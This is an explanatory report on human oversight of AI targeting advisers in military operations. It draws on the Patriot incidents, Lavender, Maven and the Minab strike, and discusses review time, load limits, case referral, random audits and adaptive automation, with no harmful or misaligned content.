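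Operators can also wait too long for better evidence. Cummings and colleagues describe an air defence coordinator who receives updates only at intervals and has to decide when to stop waiting for the next one. The operator in the example could set a time limit before taking the call, for instance by deciding to settle the matter with 90 seconds left even if the other ship has not replied.

If the operator cannot get back in time, someone else has to know that the check is incomplete. The display should keep showing the label as unchecked, with the time of each reading, until a person accepts or rejects it. A commander also needs to decide before the watch whether the system will fire or hold fire if time runs out before the check is finished. Holding fire could let a real attacker through, and firing could bring down an airliner.

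## What has happened in military operations

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot units had to decide whether their system would fire or hold fire if nobody intervened. Their choice contributed to one of two incidents in which they shot down allied aircraft. Patriot is the best documented of the military cases because the Army asked its own researchers to explain what happened. For Israel's Lavender system and the US military's Maven, most of the evidence comes from journalists, anonymous officers and people who helped build the software.

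### Patriot in Iraq

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes two incidents in which Patriot errors led to the deaths of three airmen. In the first, Patriot misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. In the second, it reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, took part in the Army's human factors review of the incidents.

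Two people in a van ran each battery's air battle, under orders from a tactical director at the battalion's command post. They had to use what they knew from outside the system, apply the rules of engagement and decide whether a shot should go ahead. Most of the time they had nothing to decide, and Major General Michael Vane, who requested the review, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

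The crew in the Tornado incident had less than ten seconds, whereas even the quick check in the earlier example, which used only evidence on the screen, took 45 seconds.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. When the false missile appeared, the tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a missile, found none and locked on to the F/A-18.

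The standby arrangement gave the crews a pause, but they had no separate decision to make when it ended. The director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the crew ever knew they had engaged an F/A-18. Hawley thinks both crews did what their training and commanders had taught them. Hawley is not neutral, having warned the Army in an unpublished 1992 paper about using Patriot in automatic mode. But the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also recommended giving operators more awareness and control of engagements.

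US Patriot units fired at 11 targets in the war. Nine were real ballistic missiles, and the other two engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft. This percentage doesn't account for the friendly aircraft that crews correctly left alone. It is also imprecise, because a result from only 11 engagements is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

### Training and staffing

The Army had known for years from operational tests that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but Hawley found that operator training and tactical procedures never addressed the problem. The developers assumed that operators would make up for the system's mistakes, and nobody tested whether they could. The units' culture also encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system without question.

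The Army also expected automation to reduce the need for skill. After the 1991 Gulf War, it gave operators less training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. Training was mostly what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills", which made crews good at routine cases but gave them little practice with ambiguous ones.

Hawley's team made two main recommendations in 2004. The first was to redesign the automation, crew roles and command arrangements so that soldiers made the firing decisions rather than just accepting the system's recommendations. The second was to develop greater expertise. The Defense Science Board added that training should include confusing scenarios with surprises.

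The Army tried a larger team because it believed two people in a van could no longer run the engagement alone. It added a fire coordination centre to the battalion command post, modelled on a warship's combat information centre. The centre had to improve the crews' understanding without using up the few seconds they had.

In a 2006 test of the new arrangement and updated software, the unit completed its training events but did not reach the required performance. Shootdowns of friendly aircraft, or the conditions that lead to them, were still too frequent. Because the unit was poorly prepared, it is hard to tell how well the new centre would have worked with a skilled crew. Army evaluators concluded that the updated system required more of its operators than the training standard prepared them for.

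By 2017, the Army had added oversight to the firing process, and trainees learned how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reports that courses were not much longer and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. This evidence suggests that adding a person to approve each shot does little unless that person has practised rejecting wrong ones. How much practice they need is less clear, because the Army never tested the longer training that Hawley wanted.

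Requiring more approval can also make a defence too slow. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before permission can be obtained. Hawley judged that the rule took Patriot out of the fight, and that it did no harm only because, by luck, no more missiles came.

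### Lavender in Gaza

Patriot's operators had seconds to act because a missile might have been on its way. The Israeli officers who reviewed Lavender's output were under a different kind of time pressure, because they were choosing people to attack. *'Lavender'* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described software that rated how likely each person in Gaza was to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at one point marked as many as 37,000 people.

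One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and doing dozens of these checks a day. The work around each check included finding the person's home, estimating how many civilians a strike would kill and choosing a weapon. Officers also described constant pressure from their superiors to produce more targets.

According to the officers, the army approved Lavender for general use after a manual review of several hundred names found it to be about 90% accurate. The errors included men with the same name as a militant and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. Checking that a target is male would catch almost none of these errors, however long the check took.

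Workload alone probably did not force the officer to be so quick. Fifty checks of 20 seconds take about 17 minutes, and 50 checks of two minutes take an hour and 40 minutes. Checking all 37,000 names for ten minutes each would take roughly 6,200 hours, which 20 analysts working 40 hours a week could finish in less than eight weeks. That is a long time in a war, but the time available for checks depended on choices about staffing and pace, whereas no one could have given the Tornado crew another minute.

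The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. This statement contradicts the officers' account of Lavender's purpose. It doesn't establish how long the reviews took, because analysts could have ignored the directives or spent only a few seconds examining each target.

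The 20-second figure is one person's estimate, and the six people who agreed to talk to a journalist may not be representative. Readers cannot assess the motives or exact jobs of anonymous sources, but soldiers who disclose such things risk punishment, so their anonymity is no sign that they were lying. The army could resolve much of the dispute by releasing the times at which officers opened and approved each target, along with an audit of a random sample. Without such records, the testimony is credible evidence that some reviews were perfunctory, but it does little to establish how common this was.

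### Maven and the smaller targeting cell

The US military's Maven Smart System, built with Palantir's software, combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors. It uses algorithms to highlight possible targets in images, and it passes strike requests along the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

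The corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq invasion, which had more than 2,000. Many regard that earlier cell as the most efficient in US military history. However, the corps did this in exercises rather than in a war, and matching the earlier cell's efficiency does not show that the corps chose targets as accurately.

The people in such a cell review what the algorithms highlight, but they also have to confirm and locate each target, filter out those they may not lawfully strike, rank the rest, assign them to firing units and assess the damage. With 20 people instead of 2,000, fewer are free to take over work when a rush begins.

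Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that one targeting officer could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, the average time per target falls from two minutes to 45 seconds. Some of the 75 seconds saved had probably been spent opening separate systems and copying data between them, so the officer may still have spent as much time thinking about each target. The estimate comes from one person and doesn't include error rates.

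Army leaders want to go further and make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. At 45 seconds each, these decisions would take 12.5 hours of work. Under the 70% ceiling on utilisation, that would require 18 people with no other duties, nearly the entire cell. At two minutes per decision, it would require 48 people.

The exercises also included an example of successful oversight. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. They could investigate the problem because they had the developers on hand and a 90-day cycle of testing and revision, whereas a reviewer in the middle of a battle has neither the developers nor the time.

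An attack in Syria suggests how an AI adviser can create work when nobody is free to do it. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that most US surveillance was trained on the compound when Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home.

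The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review, so the public does not know how much time the commander had or what else anyone knew about the vehicle. If Shabibi's account is right, the AI correctly detected the vehicle, but the vehicle was then misidentified. With most of the surveillance pointed elsewhere, the people responsible would have had little evidence to check the detection against.

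### The Minab school strike

Maven's largest known test came in the US-Israeli war on Iran. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Newsweek reports that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have had longer for each. Five officers sharing the work equally would have had about seven minutes per target, and planners could have reviewed fixed targets such as buildings before the war began.

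On 28 February 2026, the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said it killed more than 175 children and teachers. The Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack from video, open sources and interviews, and reports that at least one US missile struck the school. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) quote a US commander who said in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base.

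The cause of the strike is less certain. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) cites an unnamed official who said a preliminary assessment had found the US at fault. The New York Times reported the same conclusion and attributed the strike to outdated targeting data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of old intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Later press reports, also citing officials, said the military had ignored warnings and relied too much on AI.

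These explanations are compatible, but they would need different remedies. If the data was out of date and the reviewer saw only that data, looking longer would not have revealed the school, but a recent photograph might have. If someone raised a warning, it had to reach a person with the time and authority to remove the target from the list. Over-reliance on AI would mean people had a way to catch the error and did not use it.

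Nobody has shown publicly that Maven selected the school. Democratic lawmakers asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March whether it had, and whether a human had verified the target, Common Dreams reports. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That is a weaker claim than saying the software worked correctly, and outsiders cannot test either claim without the records. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

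Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has also said that people make the final targeting decisions, according to Newswav's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war*. His statement can be true of Minab even if the AI proposed the target. It leaves open how many other targets the same people were handling, what evidence they saw and how long they looked at it.

As of early December 2026, the Pentagon had not published its findings. Investigators reportedly submitted their report in April, but in May the commander said the inquiry was still nearing its end. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes a further demand for the results in July. Congress had still not received them at that point, according to Egypt Independent (2026), and Newsweek found them unreleased on 26 November.

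### Civilian deaths in Somalia

A single strike cannot show whether AI advice makes targeting more or less accurate overall. Shabibi's study, which Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026, compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, to which the last row here adds a calculation:

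| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths corresponds to the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to more strikes, and about 19 to more deaths per strike.

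Neither part is clearly due to Maven. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a requirement for near certainty before a strike. That change alone could have led to more strikes and more harmful ones. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so researchers cannot compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed.

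The study's more defensible conclusion is that there was no evidence in its data that Maven reduced civilian harm. Only a large improvement would show up in such data, because the rules changed at almost the same time. If Maven let crews handle more targets, it could have contributed to the first part of the increase without making any individual decision worse. To test this, researchers would need the military to release, for each strike, whether AI proposed the target and how long people spent on it.

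### What the rules require

The Patriot missile system operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control". Hawley found that nobody had clearly defined the requirement and that officials accepted little more than "a warm body" at the controls as meeting it. Current rules are more detailed, but they still describe the quality of human involvement without specifying how much is required.

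| Rule | What it asks for | Does it cover a military AI adviser? | Minimum time per decision | Maximum load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Weapons that allow commanders and operators appropriate human judgement | Only as part of a weapon system | None | None |
| UK JSP 936 | Human involvement that suits the context | Yes | None | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system | No, if the system is exclusively military | None | None |

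The US directive may not cover Maven. The Department of Defense excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and software that recommends targets to a person may or may not count as a weapon system. Probasco nevertheless lists the directive first among the policies that guide the department's responsible use of AI.

It is also unclear whether the directive still requires human judgement. Human Rights Watch reports that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 apparently removed the requirement, but in June the Arms Control Association still described the directive as containing it. The Senate committee's draft law would require the department to ensure that personnel exercise this judgement, not only that systems are designed to allow it. That would be an improvement for an operator with an AI adviser, who may have no time to exercise the judgement a system allows.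 But the phrase "appropriate levels" would still let commanders decide how many targets to assign to each person.

JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, applies to AI across defence, including unarmed advisory systems. It makes named people responsible for assessing and managing the risks of each system. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the policy wordings that Australia's partners use for AI targeting and offers five draft procedures for individual units. Units are well placed to set numbers because they know their operators' other duties.

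The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing operator workload. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For some systems that identify people remotely by face or other bodily features, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in law enforcement. This sets a minimum number of people but does not limit how many matches they handle. Article 2 excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so neither Lavender nor Maven as described here would have to comply.

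In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing was probably the one announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, with speakers from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two research institutes. Their warning is consistent with Hawley's experience of Patriot, which shot down an ally on both occasions even though a person was present.

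### Whether a minimum review time would help

If approval is not enough, a law could specify how long a reviewer must take. Suppose it required two minutes for every target:

| Case | Time taken or available | Likely effect of a two-minute minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado | Under 10 seconds | The battery could not defend itself against a real missile |
| Lavender | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account | Time for a real check, if the officer has evidence of identity and uses it |
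| The Maven officer | 45 seconds on average | At most 30 approvals an hour instead of 80 |
| Minab | Not public | Little, unless the reviewer also gets newer evidence |

A legal minimum of two minutes for approving a target would be easy to state and audit, and it would make the fastest approvals illegal. But it could not apply to defence against incoming missiles. In other operations, an officer could leave the target on the screen and do something else until the time was up, or spend the full two minutes checking for the wrong thing and find nothing.

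Requiring two minutes of review per target would also add to the workload unless commanders reduced the number of targets or brought in more reviewers. An officer who receives 40 targets an hour would need 80 minutes to review them. This would probably lead to a backlog, pressure for exemptions, or reviewers working on several targets at once and recording two minutes for each.

Limiting the load deals with this more directly, and civilian regulators have done it. US federal rules let a laboratory technologist examine at most 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. Laboratories must also set lower limits for technologists who need them. For computer-assisted screening, the Food and Drug Administration counts a slide as half if the technologist looks only at the areas the machine selected, and as one and a half if they then examine the whole slide. Regulators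 therefore know how to count the work of checking a machine, but a military headquarters often cannot leave targets until the next day, as a laboratory can with slides.

A military limit on targets per reviewer could be based on the time available for checking. If a reviewer spends 20 minutes of each hour on other duties and utilisation must stay below 70%, 22 minutes remain, enough to check 11 targets at two minutes each. At that rate, the first day of strikes on Iran would have needed four reviewers on duty at any time, or 12 over three shifts, which is a small number for an operation of that size. The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would need 91 reviewers on duty at once, so the limit would rule out meeting that goal with a cell of 20.

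Commanders could still evade the limit, for example by counting a group of buildings as one target or listing reviewers who never check the targets. The limit would also need to count dismissed targets, or reviewers would have a reason to approve whatever reached them. No experiment has shown that 11 an hour is safe and 20 is not, so any number would start as a judgement and need revision as evidence came in.

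CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* describes a joint statement of June 2026 in which many rights groups called for a ban on AI that recommends, prioritises or supports the targeting of people. A ban would stop a system like the one Abraham's sources described, and it is easier to define than adequate review. It would also remove advice that might correct human mistakes, though the Somalia data cannot show how often AI advice does this. It is unclear whether a ban would have prevented the Minab strike, because the target was a building and old data can also mislead planners who use no AI.

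For planned strikes, limiting each reviewer's load and requiring them to check recent evidence from a source other than the AI is more promising than setting a minimum review time. The evidence requirement matters most in a case like Minab, if the reports of outdated data are right. Neither measure would have given the crew in the Tornado case more than ten seconds. For decisions that short, protection has to come from what the crew practised and which default the commander chose before the missile or aircraft appeared.

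## Designing what reaches the operator and when

Even with a limit on how many cases one person reviews, the designers of an AI adviser have to decide which cases to send for review, when the adviser may interrupt the operator, and when software should take over some of the operator's other tasks to free time for checking. Any of these choices can backfire on a busy watch, and a test with an otherwise idle operator may not reveal the problem.

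### Which cases to refer

Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, model how a machine should choose which cases to refer to a person who makes more mistakes as the number of referrals rises. A common approach, referring the cases the AI is least sure about, ignores this effect. In the paper's model, the machine sorts a batch of contacts into hostile and non-hostile. It either labels a contact itself or refers it to the person, who judges it without seeing the machine's evidence.

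The machine calculates a referral index for each contact:

R(p, w) = expected cost if the machine decides − expected cost if a person with w cases decides

Here p is the machine's estimate of the probability that the contact is hostile. A high index means a person would probably improve the decision a lot, and a negative one means a person would probably make it worse. If w contacts are to be referred, the best policy is to refer the w with the highest indices. The software calculates the total gain for every feasible w and chooses the w with the largest gain. It has to recalculate the indices for each w, because each additional case lowers the person's accuracy on all the others.

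Suppose a false alarm costs 8 points, a miss costs 12 and referral itself costs nothing. The two expected costs are then:

- machine: 12p if it labels the contact non-hostile or 8(1 − p) if it labels it hostile, whichever is lower
- person: 8(1 − p) × false positive rate + 12p × (1 − true positive rate)

The person has two minutes and needs 12 seconds to check each contact. If there are ten contacts or fewer, they can check them all, with a true positive rate of 0.87 and a false positive rate of 0.046. If there are 15, they check ten and guess the other five, which lowers the true positive rate to about 0.75 and raises the false positive rate to about 0.20. The table uses the unrounded rates.

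| | Doubtful contact (p = 0.4) | Near-certain contact (p = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if the machine decides | 4.80 | 0.60 |
| Cost if a person with up to 10 cases decides | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Index with up to 10 cases | 3.96 | 0.17 |
| Cost if a person with 15 cases decides | 2.16 | 1.65 |
| Index with 15 cases | 2.64 | −1.05 |

At low load, referring even the near-certain contact to the operator is slightly better than leaving it to the machine. At 15 cases, referring it does harm because the operator is then more likely than the machine to get it wrong.

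In the search over w, for a batch of five doubtful and ten near-certain contacts, referring only the doubtful ones saves 19.8 points. Also referring five of the near-certain ones raises the saving to 20.6, but referring all 15 contacts reduces it to 2.7.

Referring a contact to the operator can delay their other duties. If each referral delayed radio calls enough to lose half a point, referring five contacts would save a net 17.3 points and referring ten would save 15.6, so the software should refer only the doubtful ones.

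Most of the harm in the example comes from the guesses, and a designer can prevent some of it. If unfinished cases kept the machine's label, referring all 15 would save about 14 points, assuming the operator chose ten to check at random. If the display also listed the most doubtful cases first, the operator would check the ten most doubtful and save the full 20.6. A long list would then do little harm if operators left cases unfinished when time ran out. Operators who rushed through the whole list would still make the extra mistakes, so the number of referrals would still matter.

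### The radar experiments

Kaza and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated radar screen. Working in two-minute rounds, participants clicked on a contact to see its speed, altitude, identification response and other details, then followed a decision tree to label it. Following the tree correctly gave the true and false positive rates in the example.

The first experiment measured how accuracy changes with load. Participants received 6, 9, 12 or 15 contacts per round, and the software gave random labels to any they had not finished. The results were within 0.1 of the predictions of a simple model in which the person checks one contact every 12 seconds and the software labels the rest at random.

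The second experiment compared informed referral, based on the index, with blind referral. In each round the machine had 30 contacts, and it used a simpler decision tree, with a true positive rate of 0.81 and a false positive rate of 0.18, to label those it did not refer. The blind rule referred seven contacts at random. The informed rule referred about six to eight per round on average, so participants did a similar amount of work under both. Informed referral led to significantly lower costs, and the difference was very consistent across the 14 participants in the analysis.

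This is good evidence for choosing cases by the machine's uncertainty, but weaker for adjusting the number referred to the operator's workload. Random referral is a weak baseline, since few designers would choose it. A harder test would compare the full rule with one that always refers the same number of contacts, picking those with the highest index. In the researchers' simulations, this fixed-number rule did almost as well when they chose a good number in advance. It would also give the operator a steadier workload.

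The researchers excluded 10 of the 28 participants from the first experiment because they had completed less than 55% of their cases. They had the most trouble keeping up, so the accuracy figures describe the faster 18. A system based on those figures would refer too many cases to a slow operator. In the second experiment, where rounds were lighter, the researchers excluded only one of 15. None of the participants had radio calls or other duties.

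The rule also depends on the machine's probabilities being accurate. They were accurate in the experiment, because the researchers generated the contacts and could count how often each branch of the machine's tree led to a hostile one. Like confidence labels, these probabilities could be badly wrong in conditions new to the machine. The model further assumes that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, which is unlikely if both rely on the same faulty radar track.

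### Random audits

A machine that is wrong but confident does not refer the case to the operator. With the costs in the example, the index is negative below a probability of about 3% even at low load, so the machine never refers a hostile aircraft that it rates at 2%. The index is also negative above about 83%, because a person following the tree would miss 13% of real attackers. The rule concerns labels, and policy may still require a person to authorise force, but that person would be authorising it against a contact whose label nobody had checked.

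Random audits can reveal such errors. The software randomly selects some of the cases it didn't refer to the operator, whatever its confidence, and a person checks them. Suppose the software settles 30 labels an hour by itself and the operator audits three of them at 45 seconds each, which takes a little over two minutes. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the audits will find an error about once every 33 hours and miss nine out of ten errors.

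Audits at this rate are therefore a poor way to catch individual errors, but they show how often the machine is wrong when it is confident. If 150 audits in a row find nothing, the error rate is probably below 2%. That many audits would take one operator 50 hours, or five hours if ten ships pooled their results. Audits detect large changes sooner. If jamming made 30% of the labels wrong, three audits an hour would have a 66% chance of finding an error in the first hour and an 88% chance within two.

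These figures depend on the auditor recognising every error, which requires evidence the machine did not use, and on the sample covering busy periods. An operator under pressure will want to postpone audits, but if errors are more common during raids, auditing only in quiet hours will overstate the machine's accuracy. One solution is to record every case and have someone else audit a random sample after the raid, which would be too late to help during that raid but could help in the next.

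Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose a system for reviewing cyber alerts on submarines that includes both kinds of audit. The software would record everything it handled alone. It would still regularly send some routine cases to the operator, partly to stop operators from approving its output by habit. This could work less well if the display marked these cases as audits, since the operator would expect to find nothing wrong.

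### When to interrupt

Even a well-chosen referral can arrive at a bad moment. Holding it until a natural break in the work makes the operator less likely to lose their place, but the threat may be too urgent to wait. One compromise is to interrupt only if the operator has failed to notice something.

*Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested this with 25 participants, mostly officer trainees and other military students. Each commanded a simulated convoy and the drones scouting ahead of it, using three large wall displays and a tabletop screen. Twice in each trial, the researchers took participants away to do another task. An eye tracker followed their gaze on the main map. If they did not notice an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the software showed a message, changed a colour or made a box blink. It showed nothing if they were already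 looking at the right place.

Participants performed significantly better with the cues. In interviews afterwards, 88% said they had not noticed the cues, so the help evidently did not annoy them. An AI adviser could use the same principle by withholding an alert about a contact that the operator is already examining.

People can look straight at a change without registering it, so software that withholds a cue once the operator has looked at the change may withhold it from someone who needs it. Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, found that busy people missed more changes in this way when they had an aid intended to prevent such misses.

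The aid was a table beside the radar that listed every change in an aircraft's behaviour, with the time and the aircraft's identity. It was a copy of the earlier table of changes that had looked promising for catching up after an interruption. In the first experiment, 51 students classified aircraft, judged how soon the hostile ones would arrive and fired missiles at them. They also had to notice when a harmless or uncertain aircraft became hostile. About half of the students had the table.

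| | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| Critical changes missed | 13.2% | 14.9% |
| Mental demand rating (1 to 10) | 6.3 | 7.2 |

The difference in missed changes was not significant, but students with the table rated the work as more demanding and let significantly more hostile aircraft hit the ship. They also missed more changes on aircraft they had looked at. They looked at the table only about 2% of the time, so an aid may harm performance even when people mostly ignore it.

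In a second experiment, 39 students only had to report critical changes, and the table helped. They made 46% of their aircraft selections through it, compared with 12.5% in the first experiment. A laboratory that tested the aid only in this way would have recommended it for operators with other duties, whom it was likely to harm.

The table might have worked better if it had listed fewer changes. It showed all 33 changes in each four-minute scenario, though only 8 were critical. Filtering the list would help a busy operator, but only as far as the software could tell which changes were critical.

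The form of an alert matters as well as its timing. *SAHRTA* (Heard, Fortune and Adams, 2020) describes software that delayed a sound for five seconds if the person was speaking or the room was noisy. If the speech or noise continued, the software used only a visual signal. This is sensible for a fuel warning, but five seconds is about a third of the time that Patriot's automatic mode allows for a veto, and an operator looking at another screen could miss a silent signal. Designers therefore need to set the longest acceptable delay separately for each kind of alert.

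### When software takes over other tasks

Software can also free up time for checking by taking over the operator's other tasks while the operator is busy. Researchers call this adaptive automation when the software takes on tasks or gives them back as the operator's load changes. The idea is decades old, and SAHRTA shows both its appeal and several of its problems.

SAHRTA used a version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery with the four tasks on separate screens, so that participants had to walk between them. Every five seconds, it estimated their workload from heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. If three estimates in a row showed overload, or if it predicted poor performance a minute ahead, it took over the tasks that the person was not working on. It could also change how people and software communicated, for example by letting participants retune a radio by voice. These are the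 results from the overload periods:

| | Fuel levels in range | Average tracking error | Time to respond to a radio request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 68% | 200 pixels | 9.8 s |
| Software takes over tasks | 93% | 116 pixels | 5.1 s |
| Software changes how it communicates | 99% | 113 pixels | 4.4 s |
| Both | 61% | 126 pixels | 3.5 s |

The combined version did best on the radio task but did worse on the fuel task than no adaptation. Heard and colleagues do not explain why, and the results may be due to chance. Ten people worked without adaptation. Eight others each tried the combined version and one of the single versions, so only about four people tried each single version. The radio times probably overstate the benefit, because the software did not recognise speech and assumed that whatever participants said was correct. Still, two changes that help separately may not help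 together, so designers should also test the combination they intend to use.

Some of the help came late because each estimate used the previous 30 seconds of data and the software usually waited for three estimates before acting. The researchers attribute some of the tracking errors to the delay before the software detected the overload and took over tracking. They required three estimates because reacting to every one would have switched the automation on and off repeatedly, which they call a "yo-yo effect". A slower trigger avoids the extra work of repeated handovers but may miss a short period of overload.

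### Help from robots

In *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates*, Aygun, Fu and colleagues report a more recent test with teams of two people and two robots on a simulated space station. The teams had two jobs, which resemble an operator's mix of shared and human-only tasks. In the shared job, a person switched off a damaged power tube, a robot repaired it, and a person switched it on again. In the human-only job, people listened to reports from a rover and marked rock formations on a map.

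Normally the robots patrolled the station's three wings and announced which wing had a damaged tube. Every 30 seconds, the software checked each person's pupil width, adjusted for the brightness of the display. If either person seemed overloaded, the robots switched to a helping mode for 30 seconds. A robot that found damage in this mode named the exact tube, waited beside it and reminded people to switch it off.

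| Average per ten-minute trial | Ordinary robots | Adaptive robots |
|---|---|---|
| Tubes repaired | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Tubes broken beyond repair | 12.2 | 9.2 |
| Formations marked correctly | 16.6 | 20.2 |

The first two differences were significant, but the third was not. The robots therefore improved the shared job, but the experiment did not show that they freed people to do the human-only job better. Helping also had a drawback, because a robot waiting beside one tube could not find new damage elsewhere.

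It is unclear how much the workload measurement contributed. The adaptive robots spent about 80% of their time in helping mode, probably because one peak in either person's pupil signal was enough to start it. They also gave more precise information in that mode, which would be useful at any workload. Aygun and colleagues argue that robots that helped all the time would have done worse because they would have stopped patrolling, but they did not test this. A better comparison would be robots that switched modes at random but still spent about 80% of their time helping. If those robots did as well as the adaptive ones, the team would not need eye trackers.

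The analysis covers 13 of the 24 pairs who took part. The researchers lost eight pairs to technical problems and excluded three because neither person's signal ever crossed the threshold, so both kinds of robot behaved identically for those pairs. A navy using such a system would also have crews like those three, so the average benefit in service would be smaller than in the analysis.

### Who starts the takeover

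Software that takes over a task can also surprise the operator. US Army aviators understood the situation better when they decided on each handover themselves, and they also did better at answering the radio. Based on the averages that Vogl and colleagues report, they scored about 69 out of 100 on the communications task when they decided and 44 when the software did. Software ran tasks for about a tenth of the time in both cases, so the amount of automation doesn't explain the gap. The aviators may have chosen better moments, or the software's unannounced changes may have made them miss calls.

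When the aviators decided for themselves, they correctly answered about 56% of questions about the immediate state of the display, such as which warning lights were on, compared with 64% when the software decided. Considering each suggestion may have taken attention away from the screen. Their overall workload ratings were almost the same either way.

The software in this experiment also had access to the script, so it could calculate workload from tasks that would arrive in the next five seconds. Real software has to infer workload from past events or approaching contacts, and will often act later.

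In Ranes and colleagues' experiment, the prompts were late by design, appearing only after the aviator's score on a task had fallen below a threshold. Aviators kept the automation on longer when they had started it without a prompt. They did not use it significantly more when it was 90% reliable than when it was 70% reliable, though four five-minute trials may have been too short for them to learn the difference. Even so, if busy people accept prompts more often and do not distinguish between good and mediocre automation, a prompt during a rush may lead them to hand a task to software that does it badly.

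The evidence favours offering help before the workload peaks and then keeping the arrangement stable. For example, a crew could agree that software will take over the log and routine position reports whenever more than a certain number of contacts are within 60 miles. The operator would know about the change in advance, and the software would not need to detect overload. The threshold for handing the tasks back would need to be much lower, so that one aircraft crossing the 60-mile line could not switch the automation on and off.

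Forced takeover is still useful when an operator stops responding, but software can safely take over only tasks it is able and allowed to do. It cannot take over the authorisation of force merely because the person responsible is overloaded, so the crew needs a second person qualified to give that authorisation.

### Two proposals from the navies

Conklin and colleagues propose to estimate the operator's load from what the submarine is doing, which requires no sensors on the crew. The technician who watches for cyber attacks also tracks contacts and helps to plan the use of weapons. The software would treat the load as high when the submarine is at periscope depth, is tracking more than 15 contacts, or has made three or more manoeuvres in an hour. Some of these conditions are predictable, so a warning could come before the operator is overloaded.

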